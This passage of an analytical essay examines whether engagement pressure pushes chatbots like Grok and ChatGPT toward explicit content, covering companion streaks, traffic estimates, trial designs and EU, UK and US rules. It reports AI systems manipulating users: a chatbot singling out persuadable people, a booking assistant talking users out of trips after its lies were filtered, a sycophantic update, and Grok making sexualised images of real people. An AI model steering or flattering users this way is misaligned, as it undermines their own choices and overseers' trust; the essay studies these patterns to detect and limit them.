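Common Sense Media also found features like those in mobile games. Users raised their relationship level by spending time with a companion and doing things it "likes". Keeping up a "streak" unlocked clothing for the companion. The app sent notifications inviting users to continue conversations, including sexual scenes.

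New clothing for a character is a prize, not a content setting, so offering it for a streak of daily visits mainly affects how often people return. If an outfit takes seven days in a row to earn and a user would otherwise have opened the app on three of them, the streak has produced four extra visits, although the user may have wanted the outfit all along. If the outfit is revealing, however, the company has made looser content the reward for heavier use.

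The notifications are harder to defend as a response to what users want. Someone who starts a sexual scene on Tuesday has consented to that scene, but a message on Wednesday afternoon may reach them at work, when they are thinking of something else. The message is more like Tom's nightly invitation than a menu entry, although Tom's invitation was meant to get him to switch something on, while Grok's notifications were meant to bring users back to something already on.

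The company also had a financial motive, because full access to Grok's companions was a premium feature. A user who grew attached to a character on the free plan would eventually have been asked to pay. This is similar to Replika's sales pitch, though Common Sense Media does not describe Grok's companions asking for payment themselves.

### More than half of the traffic

In June 2026 the technology blogger Gruber (2026) quoted a report in The Information by Grace Kay and Theo Wayt, in which two unnamed "recent xAI employees" estimated that well over half of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats or other explicit activity. Kay and Wayt attributed much of the consumer demand for Grok's video tools to its looser content rules. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, promoted the tools' popularity before its stock market flotation but didn't mention this.

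The estimate is rough. Two people gave it from their own knowledge, and "traffic" could mean requests, time or computing load, which would give very different answers if video accounts for much of the total. The estimate is also a share of traffic rather than of users, so a few heavy users can raise it. If 10 users in every 100 each make 15 explicit requests a day and the other 90 each make one ordinary request, 62.5% of requests (150 of 240) are explicit, though 90% of users never make one.

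Even an exact figure would not be evidence of steering, because users' own preferences could produce the same share. Most large AI companies restrict explicit material, so people who want it will go to the products that allow it. Suppose 5% of a million adult chatbot users mainly want explicit material. If all 50,000 of them choose the one permissive chatbot, and 4% of the remaining 950,000 choose it for other reasons, it has 88,000 users. About 57% of them came for explicit material without being steered toward it.

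The best case for xAI is that many adults enjoy erotica and can judge for themselves whether a chatbot should write it, so a company that refuses them is making that decision for them. On this view, Grok's traffic reflects demand that its rivals had been suppressing. xAI's history also supports this view, since the company marketed Grok as edgy and occasionally vulgar from the start, well before Musk began to promote user active seconds.

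Respect for adults' choices would justify xAI offering a sexy mode, and perhaps letting Ani be as explicit as the user likes. It does much less to justify streaks, since an adult who wants erotica once a week gains nothing from an incentive to return every day. It cannot justify sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, because those images harm someone other than the user who chose to make them. From December 2025, anyone with an X account could have Grok edit pictures, and users made sexualised images of real women and children on an enormous scale.

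That episode is also the clearest documented case of a company tightening a limit after loosening it. The European Commission, California's attorney general and Britain's communications regulator opened investigations. In January 2026 xAI restricted image generation to paid accounts, and X announced that it would block revealing images of real people where they were illegal. Common Sense Media and Siddiqui and colleagues both found that Grok would still make such images afterwards.

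Grok's downloads rose over the same weeks, with the daily figure for 1 to 19 January 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower that the Post cites. Looser content may have caused the rise, but so may the worldwide news coverage, and download figures don't show whether people came for explicit material or kept using the app. A manager at xAI could still have concluded that looser content attracted users, and that belief, even if wrong, may have more influence on what the company does next than the actual cause.

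### Why Ani's behaviour is not evidence of learning

Ani's instructions are enough to explain her behaviour, because a capable language model instructed to be jealous and sexual will usually comply, whatever its developers rewarded in training.

To show that training on engagement taught Grok to steer conversations toward sexual subjects, researchers would need to compare how often it raised them unprompted before and after that training, using the same instructions both times. They could also remove the instructions and see whether it still raised them. Nobody has published either test.

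Explicit chats could have shaped Grok through its training data. Common Sense Media notes that xAI trains Grok on people's conversations unless they disable this or use a private chat. Most people leave such defaults alone, so if close to half of the traffic is explicit, many explicit conversations are probably available for training. Their effect would depend on how xAI used them. Training Grok to imitate them would make it better at erotica, and perhaps quicker to assume that a user wants it. Training would specifically reward Grok for drawing people in only if it used a score that rose with time spent or return visits.

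People who spoke anonymously to the Post said Musk promoted user active seconds in meetings. They did not say that xAI used the metric as a training reward or to choose between versions of Grok. It is reasonable to suspect either use, but there is no public evidence for either.

According to the records, people at xAI made explicit material easier to get, wrote characters to hold attention and built rewards for daily use, while the owner was reportedly pressing to increase the time users spent. No published document gives engagement as the reason for loosening the limits on sexual content. The character instructions come closest, because they combine sexual content with holding the user's attention in a single character.

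### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. About two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) published a version of the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, that still barred most erotica, and said only that it was exploring a change. OpenAI has since explained that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. A December feature would have fallen within that range, so others at OpenAI may have been less sure of the date than Altman was.

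OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult content mode more than once. Some of the company's advisers reportedly objected, and in March 2026 OpenAI shelved the mode indefinitely. It was still shelved in September, when the Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that the project had run into a series of difficulties and had no launch date. ChatGPT still applied its ordinary restrictions to requests for erotica.

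OpenAI had made the plan conditional on being able to check ages and keep minors out, which remains a weak point. In October, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that in new tests by Common Sense Media, the protections OpenAI had promised for teenagers did not work as described. The tests covered the teen version of ChatGPT, not an adult mode. But failures in the teen version would make an adult mode riskier, because OpenAI would rely on the teen version to protect users it correctly identified as under 18.

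OpenAI's shelving of adult mode counts against the simplest account of engagement pressure, in which a company loosens its limits whenever doing so would raise use. If adult mode would have kept people on ChatGPT for longer, OpenAI gave that up, at least for now. It may have done so on principle, or because it decided that the harm from a child getting through, or from the headlines that would follow, would outweigh anything it stood to gain. These explanations differ mainly in what OpenAI would do if age checks became reliable and cheap.

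Employees reportedly raised concerns in both cases. Two unnamed people said that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and that the company went ahead. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size is only indirect evidence of how seriously the company took objections about sexual content.

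Two companies are too few to isolate the effect of engagement pressure. xAI was trying to catch up with larger rivals, had an owner who liked to provoke, and offered its chatbot inside a social network that already allowed explicit images. OpenAI had a far larger audience and more to lose from a scandal. Any of these differences might explain why xAI loosened its limits and OpenAI held back.

OpenAI's decision also has a downside for adults who wanted the mode, because they cannot opt in to it. Some will do without, and others will go to Grok, which offers erotica along with streaks and notifications.

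### Promises about time and revenue

In March 2026, OpenAI promised not to optimise responses for revenue, or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. The part about time on site appears to be new. OpenAI cited a section called "No other objectives" for the promise, but in October 2025 that section only barred the model from pursuing revenue or upselling for the company and did not mention time on site.

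A rule about what the model may pursue offers less protection than it appears to. It would cover a model that decided through reasoning to make a sales pitch, but not one that became slightly more flirtatious with each release because flirtatious versions did better in trials. A commitment about how the company trains its models addresses that problem, and OpenAI presents its promise this way, saying it goes beyond directly measurable behaviour to "training intent".

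The promise's status after the October 2026 revision is less certain. The wording on time was not among the red lines that Mowshowitz found unchanged. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new edition criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". This is a useful warning about thumbs-up ratings, but it is less relevant to time spent, since a chatbot can keep people talking for hours without pleasing them much.

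Other developers' statements are not directly comparable. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. This describes the character it wants the model to have, and outsiders would find it just as hard to check against training. xAI has emphasized freedom. Common Sense Media reports that the company describes Grok as willing to answer "almost any question" and as giving users a good deal of control over its tone and persona. That is a promise about content, and xAI could keep it while rewarding the model for every extra minute of use.

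The Grok case also shows a gap in OpenAI's promise. The promise covers how the company optimises the model's responses, so a company could keep it and still add streaks, relationship levels and notifications. OpenAI has separately committed never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. Instructions like Ani's would raise a different problem, because a jealous character can hold someone's attention without telling them anything biased or untrue.

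Anyone can open ChatGPT's menus to see which settings are on by default and count the screens between a user and a choice. With the March post, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, and researchers can use similar scenarios to test whether a model pushes a paid plan on someone who doesn't need it. But outsiders cannot see the reward used in training. If return visits made up a twentieth of it, the model would probably look normal in tests of single conversations, as models often did on standard tests in the experiments with simulated users.

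Checking the promise would require access to training records and to the criteria for choosing between versions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside groups that have recently begun work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It also sets out arrangements for on-site work, discussions with employees and publication. The groups' stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not engagement. But because they can already question staff on site, they are better placed than anyone else outside the company to ask whether the time users spend has ever counted towards a model's reward.

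## Tests and safeguards for keeping an unlock the user's choice

A randomised trial could show whether counting time spent towards a model's reward had changed users' settings. An outside assessor might learn that time spent had counted, but couldn't tell its effect from that alone. The company would train two versions of its chatbot from the same starting model, one with engagement signals and one without, and randomly assign adult users to them. Everybody would get the same menus, notices and opt-in setting, so any difference in unlock rates beyond chance would come from the models.

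### A trial with 100,000 users in each group

Suppose that after two months 9.0% of the users with the engagement-trained version have unlocked the setting, compared with 6.0% of the others. The gap is 3.0 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

√(0.09 × 0.91/100,000 + 0.06 × 0.94/100,000) ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2.8 to 3.2 points. Since 3.0 is a third of 9.0, the training caused about a third of the unlocks in the first group, or more if it also put some people off.

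A model might instead steer only a few people, like the chatbot that learned to single out the persuadable 2% of simulated users. Suppose training raises the unlock rate of 2% of users from 6% to 36% and leaves everyone else at 6%. The average is then

0.02 × 36% + 0.98 × 6% = 6.6%,

which is only 0.6 points higher than without the training.

| Who is steered | Unlock rates | Users in each group | Gap in points | 95% interval |
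|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in general | 9.0% and 6.0% | 100,000 | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| 2% of users | 6.6% and 6.0% | 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 2% of users | 6.6% and 6.0% | 5,000 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 1.6 |

With 5,000 users in each group, the trial would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 26,000 users in each group. Yet the effect on the steered users is large, since the training caused five-sixths of their unlocks.

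A company with fewer users could rank them before the trial, for example by how often they had accepted the chatbot's earlier suggestions. If the top tenth contained all the steered users, the unlock rates in that tenth would be 12% and 6%, and 500 people from it in each group would be enough to detect the gap (95% interval 2.5 to 9.5 points). If the top tenth contained only half of the steered users, the gap would shrink to 3 points and the interval would include zero. The company has to fix the ranking in advance because searching hundreds of subgroups afterwards will turn up some large gaps by luck.

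Training also introduces chance variation, which adding users doesn't reduce. Two models trained by the same method can turn out differently, so a trial with one model of each kind can't by itself separate the effect of the method from this variation. Suppose three models trained without engagement signals had unlock rates of 5.6%, 6.0% and 6.5%. A gap of 0.6 points between the two kinds of model would then mean little, however many people took part, while a gap of 3.0 would still stand out. To catch targeted steering, a company would probably need several training runs of each kind, which is expensive.

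### What the two versions should differ in

Companies already run trials much like this to raise engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days each. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

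Meta's method also shows why it is hard to train a comparison model "without engagement signals". The company selected some of the training data using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up. But the main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Removing only the predictions would leave a model still trained to be engaging. The comparison model would also need annotators to judge something else, such as whether a reply did what the user asked.

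Even a clean comparison mixes the effects of steering and quality. If engagement training makes a chatbot better at fiction, more people will write stories with it, reach the limit and unlock the setting for their own reasons. A third group of users could help separate the two effects. They would get the engagement-trained model with a filter that rewrites any unrequested mention of the setting but leaves answers to questions alone. If 7.0% of them unlocked the setting, against 9.0% without the filter and 6.0% with the other model, unrequested mentions would account for two points of the three-point gap. The remaining point could come from better stories or more suggestive ones, and someone would have to read the conversations to tell which.

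A seven-day trial is also rather short. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. In the study where people used the chatbot repeatedly, this affected whether they said goodbye to it, which the researchers treated as a sign of attachment. A single exposure had no such effect. Priya's chatbot took a week to interest her in the setting, so a one-week trial might end just as the chatbot's effect began.

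### Clues in ordinary records

A company that hasn't run a trial can still use its chat logs and settings records to decide where to look, but each of the obvious measures can be misleading.

One measure of whether an unlock was the user's choice is who mentioned the setting first in the chat log. This can mislead when the user is the first to mention a subject that the chatbot had been leading up to for weeks, as with sexual content in companion chats. It can also mislead when a horror writer asks for a scene that the default blocks, and the chatbot explains which setting blocks it. The chatbot mentioned the setting first, but the writer already wanted the scene. Counting replies to blocked requests separately fixes the second error but not the first.

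Unlocks soon after a mention are weaker evidence of the chatbot's influence than they seem. Suppose 1,000 people are going to unlock the setting this week whatever happens, and a chatbot that detects their interest mentions it to 800 of them an hour beforehand. Then 80% of unlocks follow a mention, even though the mentions caused none of them. Comparing unlocks in the hour after each mention with those in the hour before doesn't help, because a chatbot is unlikely to mention a setting that is already on, so few unlocks will fall in the hour before. A short window also misses unlocks that a mention does cause, if the user acts on it a week later.

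Reversals seem like a better guide, because we might expect people who were pushed into a choice to undo it. Ofcom staff and Britain's Behavioural Insights Team tested this idea on a mock social media site (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025, *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice?*). They had 3,500 British adults choose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content" when they signed up. Participants then browsed 24 posts, up to half of which contained hate, violence or misinformation, and could change their setting with one click.

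When neither option was pre-selected, 24.4% of people chose reduced content, compared with 14.9% when the page pre-selected all content. So about one in nine of the people who ended up with all content under that default would have chosen reduced content if neither option had been pre-selected. The researchers expected more people in that group to switch afterwards, but switching rates did not differ significantly. In the group with no default, 87% kept their choice, and the share was similar in the other groups.

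Shakhina and colleagues suggest that some users have no strong preference between the two options, which would explain why the default changed their choice and why they didn't change it back. In that case the default did them little harm, but it still determined their setting, so a low reversal rate is not evidence that people chose freely. The test lasted only minutes, though, and people who live with a setting for months may behave differently.

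The participants' explanations had a similar weakness. Of those who kept their setting, 48% said it was the right option for them, and the three most common reasons were the same whichever setting they had kept. These answers don't show whether people chose their setting or merely accepted it. Among the 111 people who switched from reduced content to all content, 65% said they were curious to see what would change. They were probably being honest, but an AI companion that hints at "a side of me you haven't seen" also makes users curious, and those users would give the same reason.

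### What an outsider can test

Only the company can assign people to differently trained models, see every unlock and look back through months of conversations. It can also test a model before anyone uses it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta scores new versions of an assistant on their answers to the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations. A company could use a similar set of prompts to count how often each version mentions a content setting without being asked. If the old version mentioned it in 24 replies and the new one in 48, the increase would probably not be due to chance. The test would miss a chatbot that first mentions the setting in the third week of a romance, unless the set included conversations that long.

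Outside researchers can use test accounts to check a setting's default, count the clicks needed to turn it on or off, and record what the chatbot brings up without being asked. They can repeat their scripts after each update, or give accounts different personalities and compare the results. They can't measure how many real users unlock anything, because they decide themselves whether each test account does.

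Targeted hints are harder to detect. If a chatbot hints to a random 2% of accounts, 50 test accounts have a 64% chance of including at least one that gets a hint, and 150 have a 95% chance. But if it hints only to lonely people who write late at night, 150 test accounts run by office workers at midday may never get one. Testers therefore need accounts that behave like the people most at risk, with weeks of history the chatbot can draw on.

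Outsiders could get closer to a real trial by recruiting volunteers. Nouwens and colleagues used a browser extension to vary the cookie pop-ups people saw. A similar extension could hide a chatbot's unrequested mentions of a setting from a random half of the volunteers. If 7% of that half unlocked the setting, compared with 9% of the others, the trial would need about 2,900 volunteers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would measure the effect of the mentions but would not show whether engagement training had produced them.

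### Limiting what the chatbot may offer

The most direct safeguard is to bar the chatbot from offering the setting unless the user asks about it or requests something it blocks. Nobody seems to have tested this rule in a trial. Complaints from Replika's reviewers about uninvited advances and sales offers support it, as does OpenAI's similar rule against pushing paid plans. Outsiders can also catch violations by reading a transcript.

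A chatbot could follow the rule and still steer users toward the unlock by leading a story up to the limit until they ask for more. The booking assistant showed a similar problem when it learned to talk people out of trips after a filter removed its lies. The company would therefore need to track how often users reach the limit as well as how often the chatbot mentions the setting.

The rule also disadvantages adults who would like the material but don't know the setting exists. A company can reduce this problem by asking everyone once, on a plain screen, and then offering the setting only in the menu.

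### Asking everyone once

Ofcom has tested such a screen against both possible defaults, and its *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) gives the share of adults who ended up with reduced content on its mock platform.

| Option already selected | Adults with reduced content |
|---|---|
| All content | 15% |
| Neither | 24% |
| Reduced content | 42% |

When neither option was preselected, 76% chose all content, but only 58% had it when the reduced version was the default. The restrictive default kept about 18 in every 100 adults from the fuller version they would probably have chosen if asked, or roughly a quarter of those who would have chosen it. This is the best available estimate of how often a protective default keeps adults from material they want. The estimate is rough for chatbots because Ofcom tested the restrictive default in a separate, smaller experiment, and the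 posts contained hate and violence rather than erotica. People are also less likely to give up erotica they actively want than a fuller news feed.

A screen with no default can still influence what people choose. When Shakhina and colleagues put examples of sensitive content on the page, the share choosing the reduced version rose from 24% to 29%. In the group with no default, only five participants had clicked "Learn more" to see such examples. Ofcom's *Unlocking choice* (2025), a later trial with more than 3,650 adults, found that changing the wording had no effect. Offering a more detailed set of choices had the largest effect, with more than seven in ten people using the controls to reduce what they saw.

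Separate choices are probably still the better design for chatbots, because nobody would have to unlock gore and erotica just to get realistic swearing. But a company that replaces one switch with five should expect that change alone to affect the number of restrictions, and shouldn't treat either total as the true level of demand.

### Turning it off again

A setting that takes one click to turn on should take one click to turn off, in the same place. The evidence on friction suggests that extra steps mostly stop people who care only a little, so hiding the off switch would keep many mildly dissatisfied users from turning the setting off. Equal effort is easy to provide and check, but it won't undo the effect of pushing users toward a setting. Ofcom's participants needed only one click to change their setting, yet those the default had swayed were no more likely to change it than the others.

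Age checks make the setting harder to turn on than off at first, because an adult may have to show an identity document or have their face scanned to turn it on. A company can limit this effort by checking once and recording that the account belongs to an adult. Someone who turned the setting off could then turn it back on without another check, so they would have less reason to leave it on when they weren't using it.

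The setting could also expire, or the product could ask users now and then whether they still want it. The nearest evidence on reminders comes from the trial by Shakhina and colleagues, where nearly nine in ten people kept their setting when asked to review it, so a reminder would probably leave most settings as they were. Expiry has a stronger effect because the setting turns off unless the user acts, but people who deliberately chose the material would have to keep renewing their choice.

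Expiry also removes less of the incentive to hint than one might hope. In the worked example, a hint produced a net gain if at least about 17 messages followed the unlock, and a user who sends 500 messages a month sends about 17 a day. The setting would have to lapse every day to cancel the gain, and even then some users would renew it. Unlocking one story at a time would come close to that and might suit writers, since many want explicit scenes in one book and not in another. Such frequent renewal would be a nuisance for someone who talks to a companion every evening.

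### Taking unlocks off the scoreboard

A product team whose targets include the number of unlocks has an obvious reason to push for them. Dropping unlocks from the targets removes that reason, but an indirect one remains if unlocks bring users back. Li and colleagues describe Meta's system for scoring new versions of its assistant, which predicts whether a user will return for another session within six hours. Meta uses the scores to choose between training checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, and to adjust the assistant's hidden instructions. In 113 later comparisons with live experiments, the scores never showed a significant gain where the experiment showed a significant loss, or the reverse.

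Suppose a company used the same kind of score for a chatbot with an explicit mode. A version whose hints led people to unlock the mode and return that evening would score well, even though the score doesn't count unlocks. The company would also have favoured that version before any user had tried it. Subtracting a separate average reward for each setting solves part of this problem during training, but the choice between versions needs its own check.

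A more useful safeguard would be to keep counting unlocks and treat an unexplained rise as a reason to delay a launch. With 100,000 users on each version, a rise of 0.6 percentage points would be visible. Reviewers could then read a sample of the conversations that led up to unlocks and see whether the new version had written better stories or mentioned the setting more often. Adults could still turn the setting on whenever they wanted. But the safeguard depends on managers being willing to hold back a version that people use more, which OpenAI failed to do with its sycophantic update.

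### European rules on consent and manipulation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count as consent to the use of personal data. The EU's highest court applied this rule to cookies in 2019. The rule covers how a company uses people's data, not what its chatbot writes, so it doesn't directly ban a pre-ticked box for mature content. It matters more for how the company uses the resulting chats, because explicit chats can reveal a person's sex life or orientation, which the regulation protects especially strictly. A company that relied on consent to train on such chats would need explicit consent for that use, and an unlock alone would hardly qualify.

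Two other EU laws deal with manipulation, but both leave gaps. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It defines platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, so a private conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside it. The AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Exposing a user to unwanted swearing would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

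The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would turn the existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific duties for digital products (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would blacklist dark patterns and require an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, so the proposal is not yet binding.

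Such a law could cover designs like Tom's nightly full-screen invitation. Priya's chatbot is a harder case because it pressures her through ordinary sentences in a story. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome much of the proposal but leave open whether it would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

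### British duties on content controls

British law comes closest to requiring an active choice. *User empowerment duties*, section 15 of the Online Safety Act 2023, covers tools that let adults reduce or flag certain content. The largest services must offer every registered adult the earliest possible opportunity to keep or change the default for each tool, and the duty continues until the person has answered. The section doesn't set the default, so a service may leave a filter off by default if it asks users whether to keep that setting.

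No chatbot is yet required to give its users this choice. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published in July 2026, lists X, TikTok and YouTube among the services subject to the duty, but no standalone chatbot. ChatGPT appears in a different category, and only for its search function. The duty also covers a narrow range of content. Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026) names material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, along with abusive and hateful content, but not erotica.

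The duty hasn't started even for the listed services. Ofcom's consultation on the detailed code closed on 2 October, and the law firm Slaughter and May reports that the final version is due by mid-2027. Two Acts passed in April 2026 give ministers powers to extend online safety rules to chatbots by regulation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. The Acts mainly address illegal content and the protection of children, so they may do little for an adult whom a chatbot has persuaded to turn on a lawful setting.

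### American laws on companion chatbots

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

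The rules closest to content settings mainly protect minors. Most of the laws require reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit content from minors and to prevent manipulative engagement, such as points or rewards for use. Grok's streaks and relationship levels seem to fit that description, but an adult who unlocks revealing outfits through daily visits gets no comparable protection.

New York's original law had no special rules for minors. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that on 28 October the state banned a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, effective 1 January 2027. In September, California passed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. The auditor could also check how often a chatbot brings up restricted material, at least with younger users.

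Rules for children also affect adults, because a company can't treat the two groups differently without finding out which users are children. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the state will require providers to use several methods of checking age. At least one must work without a government-issued identity document, and providers must delete the age data after the check. Those conditions should make the check less likely to deter adults who are embarrassed to have their names linked to erotica.

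Adults may get more help from general consumer law, which in most states forbids deceptive business practices. In October eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. A company could face a similar claim if its chatbot falsely told users they needed an explicit mode to continue their story. An accurate, friendly reminder repeated every evening would be much harder to challenge as deception.
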